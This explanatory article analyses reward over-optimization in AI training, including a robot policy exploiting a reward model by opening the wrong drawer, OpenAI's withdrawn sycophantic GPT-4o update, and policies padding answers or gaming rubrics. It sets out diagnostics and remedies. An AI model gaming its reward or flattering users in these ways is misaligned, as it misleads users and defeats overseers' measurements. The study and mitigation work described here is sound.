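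Training against Robometer raised the success rate, but whether it made the robot better overall depends on the harm from opening the wrong drawer. If that harm is c times the benefit of opening the right one, training changes the average benefit by 10.2 − 10.9c points per 100 attempts, so the robot gets worse overall if c is greater than 0.94. The success rate doesn't measure this harm, so judges should record harmful failures separately from harmless ones.

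Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. It looked accurate overall because most failures were attempts that achieved little and scored low. The average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. By the covariance identity, light optimization makes an outcome more common if it scores above the overall average, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both increased. Checking against a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, would not have revealed the problem, because it gave both outcomes an average of 0.95. KL divergence would not have revealed it either, because policies trained on sound rewards diverged about as much.

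Luo and colleagues turned this explanation into a check that needs no training:

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation tasks.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Expect wrong-object failures to increase if they score higher on average than the attempts they would replace.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any attempt. On a second task, the robot had to stack one of two cubes on a block, and stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. In one arrangement of the cubes, the check predicted exploitation, and wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two others, it predicted no exploitation, and wrong-cube stacks fell to zero. The check took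 between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

Nine studies of two tasks are a small sample, and the check requires someone to name the fault in advance. Strong optimization can also favour an outcome with a low average reward but a few very high scores. A chatbot's developers could apply the same check by sampling answers, labelling those that endorse a user's mistake, and comparing the average reward of the labelled answers with the average for all answers to the same prompts.

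### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025) attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) describes the training and testing in more detail.

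The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose agreeing with a mistaken user loses 0.5 points of reward, and three changes each raise the reward for agreeing by 0.2 points. With only one of the changes, agreeing still loses 0.3 points, so training discourages it, but with all three it gains 0.1 points, so training encourages it.

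OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the release:

- Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. None of those it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users, people seemed to like it. These tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.
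- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

OpenAI released the model because of positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

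This looks like over-optimization rather than overfitting, because the model also pleased users in the A/B tests, who wrote new prompts. But OpenAI published no scores from successive checkpoints, so outsiders can't tell whether quality rose before it fell or how much the thumbs ratings contributed. Lambert suspects that the ratings overpowered the main reward because reinforcement learning improves whichever objective it can improve most easily, but he presents this as an intuition.

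More held-out data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. Thumbs ratings were part of both the reward and the A/B tests, so both had the same error. If users give more thumbs-up ratings to answers that agree with them, new users will too.

A sycophancy test with known answers would probably have caught at least part of the problem. A tester could present the same factual claim twice, once as a user who believes it and once as a user who doubts it. A model that agrees with both users must be wrong once. OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. A test of factual claims would not have covered the model's encouragement of anger or impulsive decisions. To catch that, experts would have had to read whole conversations with sycophancy in mind.

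Asking another language model which answer was better might not have worked. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from about the same period, as judges. The models preferred the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while human raters preferred it in about half. The raters were reading flattery meant for someone else, which may be easier to resist than flattery about their own ideas.

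### When nobody can measure the goal

Some answers are too hard for any available judge to assess, such as a research plan in a new field or advice whose effects take years to appear. A team can still detect overfitting, because measuring the generalization gap requires only the proxy, but it can't rule out over-optimization. Suppose the proxy and every available judge score the trained policy two points higher than the starting one. Quality may have risen by two points, or it may have fallen by one while an error they all share grew by three. Both cases produce the same scores, so the team can't use them to tell which happened.

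Editing an answer and scoring it again can show that the proxy is faulty. People who can't tell whether a research plan will work may still know that changing "probably" to "certainly" without new evidence doesn't improve it. If the edited plan gets a higher score, the proxy is wrong about that feature. This doesn't show whether the policy has become worse overall, since training may have improved its answers in other ways.

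Disagreement between judges also limits how accurate they can all be. Suppose two judges each choose the better answer in 100 pairs and disagree on 30. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so they make at least 30 errors between them and can't both be more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this kind of reasoning to find every evaluation of the judges that is logically consistent with their answers, without assuming that their errors are independent. But agreement can't show that the judges are right, because two judges that agree on all 100 pairs could both be wrong every time.

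After the April GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the expert testers' unease could have stopped the update, but the rule could also stop a better model just because its tone is unfamiliar to testers.

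## Which remedies work for which fault?

More prompts help when a policy has memorized its training prompts. More or better-chosen comparisons help when a reward model mispredicts its raters' preferences. If the raters or tests reward the wrong thing, only a different metric will help. Early stopping and KL penalties can limit the damage from any of these faults without correcting them.

### More prompts

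An overfitted policy earns reward partly by recognizing its training prompts. Adding more prompts makes this harder, as the CoinRun scores showed, but the new prompts need to be varied, because a thousand rewordings of ten questions still have only ten answers to memorize.

In the first section's invented example, more prompts could remove most of run A's shortfall but only about one of run B's 35 points.

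More prompts can even make run B's fault more consistent. A policy that has learned to pad its answers to cooking questions may still answer tax questions briefly, because padding has never earned it reward there. If the team adds prompts about tax, medicine and travel but keeps the same reward model, padding will earn reward on all of them, and the policy will learn to pad whatever the subject.

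### Early stopping

Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the end of training or, with best-of-n, drawing fewer answers. It can help with both faults, but the team has to choose the stopping point differently for each. For overfitting, the team can keep the checkpoint with the highest proxy score on held-out prompts. In over-optimization, that score keeps rising after quality peaks, so the same rule would keep the last checkpoint, which may be the worst. The team instead needs a judge to score answers on the intended goal.

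Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule that needs no goal scores during training, only a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. It applies to tasks with a finite number of situations and actions, such as finding a way across a small grid. They describe a policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action and adding up the results gives the policy's total reward. A reward is therefore a direction in the space of these lists, and the angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree. (The angle ignores directions in which no policy can move.)

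Suppose the true reward is at an angle of at most θ from the proxy. A training step that moves the policy at an angle φ from the proxy's direction is then at most φ + θ from the true reward's direction. The step is certain to raise the true reward if φ + θ is less than 90°, which is the same as

cos φ > sin θ.

The team can calculate cos φ from the proxy alone. It is the proxy reward a step gains per unit of distance, divided by the most that a step in any direction could gain per unit. Training starts by moving straight along the proxy's direction, where cos φ is 1. Later the policy reaches limits, because it can't take an action less than 0% of the time, so its path bends away and cos φ falls. The rule is to stop when cos φ drops below sin θ. Training therefore stops once a step gains less than 50% of the maximum per unit of distance if θ is 30°, or less than 87% if θ is 60°.

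Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments where they knew the true reward. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it. But stopping early also reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the environment. The rule protects against every possible true reward within θ of the proxy, so it stops training as soon as any of them would start to fall. In about four fifths of the experiments, the true reward would not have fallen anyway, so stopping early could only reduce it.

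The rule is therefore best suited to cases where a decline would be much worse than a missed gain. If θ is too small, however, the rule fails and the policy may over-optimize as badly as it would have without it. Estimating θ requires some judgments of the goal, such as expert ratings. For a chatbot, measuring the distance moved would also be hard, because nobody can list how often it gives every possible answer. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating these frequencies from samples, but warn that this may be resource-intensive and noisy.

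### KL penalties

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their main reinforcement-learning experiments and varied it in a separate one, using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. With a penalty, the gold score levelled off sooner. But at any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty only determined how far the policy moved from its starting point, as early stopping does.

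The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the proxy gap. A team that plotted only the proxy score against KL divergence would wrongly conclude that the penalty had improved the trade-off.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training. PPO itself limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit slowed the policy's drift from the starting model and seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty did, though the researchers did not know why.

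Later experiments show that the strength of the penalty matters, though they mostly measure the final result of a run, not the shape of the curve. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a strong enough penalty eliminated the decline in gold score but greatly reduced performance. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) trained policies to summarize Reddit posts and found that tuning the penalty improved the best gold score PPO could reach. However, retraining the reward model in stages gave higher gold scores than any penalty they tried, even at the same KL divergence. This fits the earlier finding, since a better reward model can raise the curve and a penalty only selects a point on it.

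The limits in earlier sections suggest that, with light tails, a KL penalty restrains useful and harmful changes alike. The possible gain in quality and the possible growth of the proxy gap are both proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so reducing the divergence from 8 nats to 2 halves both. The limit that Aouad and colleagues derived implies that the amount of divergence worth allowing depends on the number of comparisons.

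### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of reward models helps with errors that differ between its members. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The table shows the three combined scores for each of three invented answers, with a penalty of half the variance.

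| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Overrated by one model | 1.2, 0.9, 4.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Overrated by all five | 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The average still ranks the second answer above the sound one, because one large error is enough to raise the average. The other two rules rank the sound answer above the second. All three rules rank the third answer first, because the models agree about it.

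The researchers trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the order of the data and the starting weights of the final scoring layer. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels and the final scores. With best-of-n and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles beat the average single model's final gold score by about 30%. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, the advantage rose to about 75%. The gold score did not decline at up to 12,500 draws when they used the ensemble's lowest score or penalized variance, but it did decline when they used the plain average with noisy labels.

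Under PPO, these two cautious rules reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, eliminating it took a weight of 0.2 and reduced performance. Ensembles of four and five models did about equally well, so adding many more models helps little.

These experiments leave out the errors that an ensemble is least able to correct. The labels were flipped at random, so they did not imitate raters with a consistent bias, and the same gold model supplied the labels and judged the results. All five reward models started from the same pretrained model, which makes shared errors more likely. In the study by Eisenstein and colleagues, even ensembles whose members were pretrained separately rewarded unnecessary lists.

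An ensemble of reward models can't correct label error, because every member learns the same bias from the same raters. It doesn't help with an overfitted policy either, because if the policy has memorized good answers to its training prompts, all five models will rightly score those answers highly.

### Fresh labels on current answers

The most direct remedy for coverage error is to collect comparisons in rounds. The team trains the policy for a while, asks raters to compare its current answers, retrains the reward model with these comparisons, and then resumes training the policy.

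Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. A single round that covers a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, reaches a gold score of d(α − β log d). If the team covers the same distance in k equal rounds, each round gains

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

Multiplying by k and writing log(d/k) as log d − log k gives the total:

d(α − β log d + β log k).

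The rounds therefore add βd log k to the gold score.

For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the invented values from the second section, a single round peaks at d = 2.72 with a gold score of 1.36. Splitting that distance into four rounds adds 0.5 × 2.72 × log 4 = 1.88, for a total of 3.24. At d = 7.39, where a single round's gold score is back to zero, four rounds would reach 5.12.

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds βd log 2, so going from four rounds to eight adds as much as going from two to four, but takes four more rounds of labelling instead of two.

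The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues leave testing both assumptions to later work. The assumptions may well fail if the labeling budget is fixed, because four rounds would then split the comparisons that one round could have used, and reward models trained on fewer comparisons do worse. The formula also can't hold for very large k, since it implies that the gain grows without limit as the rounds become smaller and more numerous. Because the rounds do not change α, they do not recover the gains that Gao and colleagues attribute to independent noise in the proxy.

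Fresh labels don't correct label error, because the same raters will go on approving the mistakes that they miss.

### Updating the reward model without new labels

New labels are slow and expensive, so some researchers try to adapt the reward model without them. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons but give each one a weight, the ratio of how likely the policy is to write the two answers now to how likely it was at the start:

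w = (p₁ · p₂) / (q₁ · q₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the current policy's probabilities for the two answers, and q₁ and q₂ are the starting policy's. If training has made one answer three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the comparison counts six times as much.

Weighting the old comparisons can help a reward model that is too small to score every kind of answer correctly. Ordinary training makes such a model most accurate on the starting policy's answers, and more comparisons of those answers don't change that. The weights shift its accuracy towards the answers the policy gives now, but they can't add information about answers missing from the old comparisons.

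The researchers retrained the reward model up to twice during training, and each time they also began measuring the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. A gold model judged the resulting Reddit summaries against reference summaries. Averaged over three runs, the win rate for a 1-billion-parameter model was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. The gain on a chatbot task was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5% for a small Qwen model in a single run.

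Much of the improvement may not come from the weights. In a separate comparison with one run per method, PPO reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the starting point for the KL penalty gave 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. If quality was still rising against the old reward model, the original PPO run had probably stopped before its peak rather than after it.

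The researchers also flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, because large weights make the estimates noisy. This turns a weight of 6 into 1.002 and a weight of a million into 1.014. The old comparisons counted almost equally unless the probabilities had changed by far larger factors. The results are therefore better evidence for training in stages than for reweighting. Retraining may have helped partly because each new reward model had different accidental errors, but the experiments did not test this.

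In R2M, a method from Huang and colleagues, the reward model reads the policy's internal activations as well as the text of each answer. After every training step, R2M takes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and updates a small part of the reward model to separate them further. Adding R2M to RLOO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.9% to 24.8% for the Qwen model and from 28.4% to 34.5% for the Llama model. Answers also became shorter, so the gain did not come from length. The policies moved further from their starting points with R2M than without it, which suggests that moving further does less harm when the reward model adapts.

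The reward model also became more accurate on held-out preference data, rising from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. But its new training labels come from its own scores. If it scores confident mistakes too highly, it will label them as the better answers, and training on those labels will raise their scores further. The accuracy gain can't rule this out, because the raters who labelled the held-out data may also have overrated confident mistakes.

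### Length control

If the raters or tests reward the wrong thing, the team has to change the metric. The new metric will be another proxy, so training can over-optimize it too.

The simplest change is to subtract λ points of reward for every token. By the covariance identity, answers at first stay the same length if the adjusted reward has no covariance with length, which requires

λ = Cov(length, reward) / Var(length).

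In the third section's example, the covariance was 28 and the standard deviation of length was 40 tokens. This gives λ = 28/1,600 = 0.0175, so an answer with 100 extra tokens needs 1.75 extra points to make up for its length.

Adjusting for length removes deserved credit along with undeserved, as in the boiled-egg example. With a correlation of 0.7 between length and reward, it removes 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in reward. A policy can also now gain reward by leaving out a 20-token warning, which avoids a 0.35-point deduction, if the reward model gives the warning less than 0.35 points. It can also gain reward through features that add no length, such as a confident tone.

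### Rubrics for the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a proxy score has to be accurate mainly among the best answers. They rank the starting policy's answers by proxy score, from u = 0 (worst) to u = 1 (best), and use u as the reward. Ideal training with a KL penalty then multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(su), where s is the strength of optimization. At s = 10, the KL divergence from the starting policy is only 1.3 nats, but the top tenth of the ranking gets 63% of the probability and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

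If the proxy ranks answers perfectly, the trained policy's answers are on average better than 90% of the starting policy's. If the proxy ranks the worse half of the answers backwards, this figure falls by only 0.2 points. If it ranks the better half backwards, the figure falls to 60%, and with stronger optimization it approaches 50%, which is no improvement.

This model assumes that equally good answers always get the same proxy score, so it can't represent a reward model that gives a higher score to the longer of two equally good answers. But it does explain why a reward model can be right about most answers and still be a poor guide for training.

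The researchers' remedy is a rubric for each prompt, a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share it meets. To make the rubric more accurate among the best answers, they gave GPT-4.1 two excellent answers, asked what distinguished them and added the difference as a criterion. In one medical example, two answers tied until the rubric required a mention of urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

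They then trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. The table shows its win rates with three kinds of rubric.

| Rubric | Health questions | Finance questions |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 49.6% |

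GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so this test would not reveal any mistaken preferences GPT-4.1 has. The policy's score also rose from 0.300 to 0.351 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-curated rubrics, which makes it more likely that the answers really improved.

In longer training runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Refining the rubrics delayed the decline considerably but didn't prevent it. The refined rubrics agreed with the judge on only 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3% for the initial ones, counting ties as errors. A policy could exploit the remaining disagreement by mentioning whatever rubrics tend to ask for, such as urgent imaging, even when the patient doesn't need it.

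### Better raters and credit for admitting ignorance

Slower or better-informed raters reduce label error because they notice more mistakes. Even a modest improvement can change what training encourages. Suppose a persuasive false claim gains an answer 0.4 points when raters miss it and costs 2 points when they notice it. If they notice it with probability q, the average effect is

0.4(1 − q) − 2q = 0.4 − 2.4q.

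The claim raises the average reward if raters notice it less than one time in six. Quick raters who notice 10% of such claims reward them with 0.16 points on average, while careful raters who notice 30% penalize them by 0.32 points. Training on the careful raters' scores would discourage these claims, but it would still encourage any kind of error they notice less than one time in six.

Careful labels also cost more. If each takes ten times as long, the budget for 10,000 quick comparisons pays for only 1,000 careful ones. That is below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found, so a team that switched to careful labels could replace label error with sampling error. It may do better to keep the quick labels and use the careful ones to find and correct particular biases.

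For tasks with known answers, credit for admitting ignorance discourages guessing, but training can over-optimize this score too if the credit is too large.

Credit for admitting ignorance also fails when the policy has overfitted. A policy that has memorized the answers to its training questions is right every time during training, so admitting ignorance never earns more than answering, and training doesn't teach it to do so. It will then answer new questions confidently when it should decline. The team has to add new training questions before the credit can help.

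### Matching the remedy to the fault

A policy can have several of these faults at once and need more than one of the remedies in the table.

| Fault | Remedy that works | Remedy that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The policy has memorized its training prompts | More varied prompts, or stopping when the held-out proxy score peaks | Better raters or an ensemble |
| The reward model has too few comparisons | More comparisons, helped by an ensemble | More prompts for the policy, or more passes through the same comparisons |
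| The comparisons don't include answers like the policy's | Fresh labels on current answers, and until then stopping when a judge's score peaks | More comparisons of the starting policy's answers, or stopping by the held-out proxy score |
| The raters reward the wrong thing | Better-informed raters, or a metric that corrects the particular bias | More labels from the same raters, or an ensemble trained on them |
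| The scoring rewards guessing | Moderate credit for admitting ignorance, or a penalty for wrong answers | More questions with the same scoring |
| The tests accept wrong answers or reject right ones | Repairing the tests | More problems with the same kind of tests |
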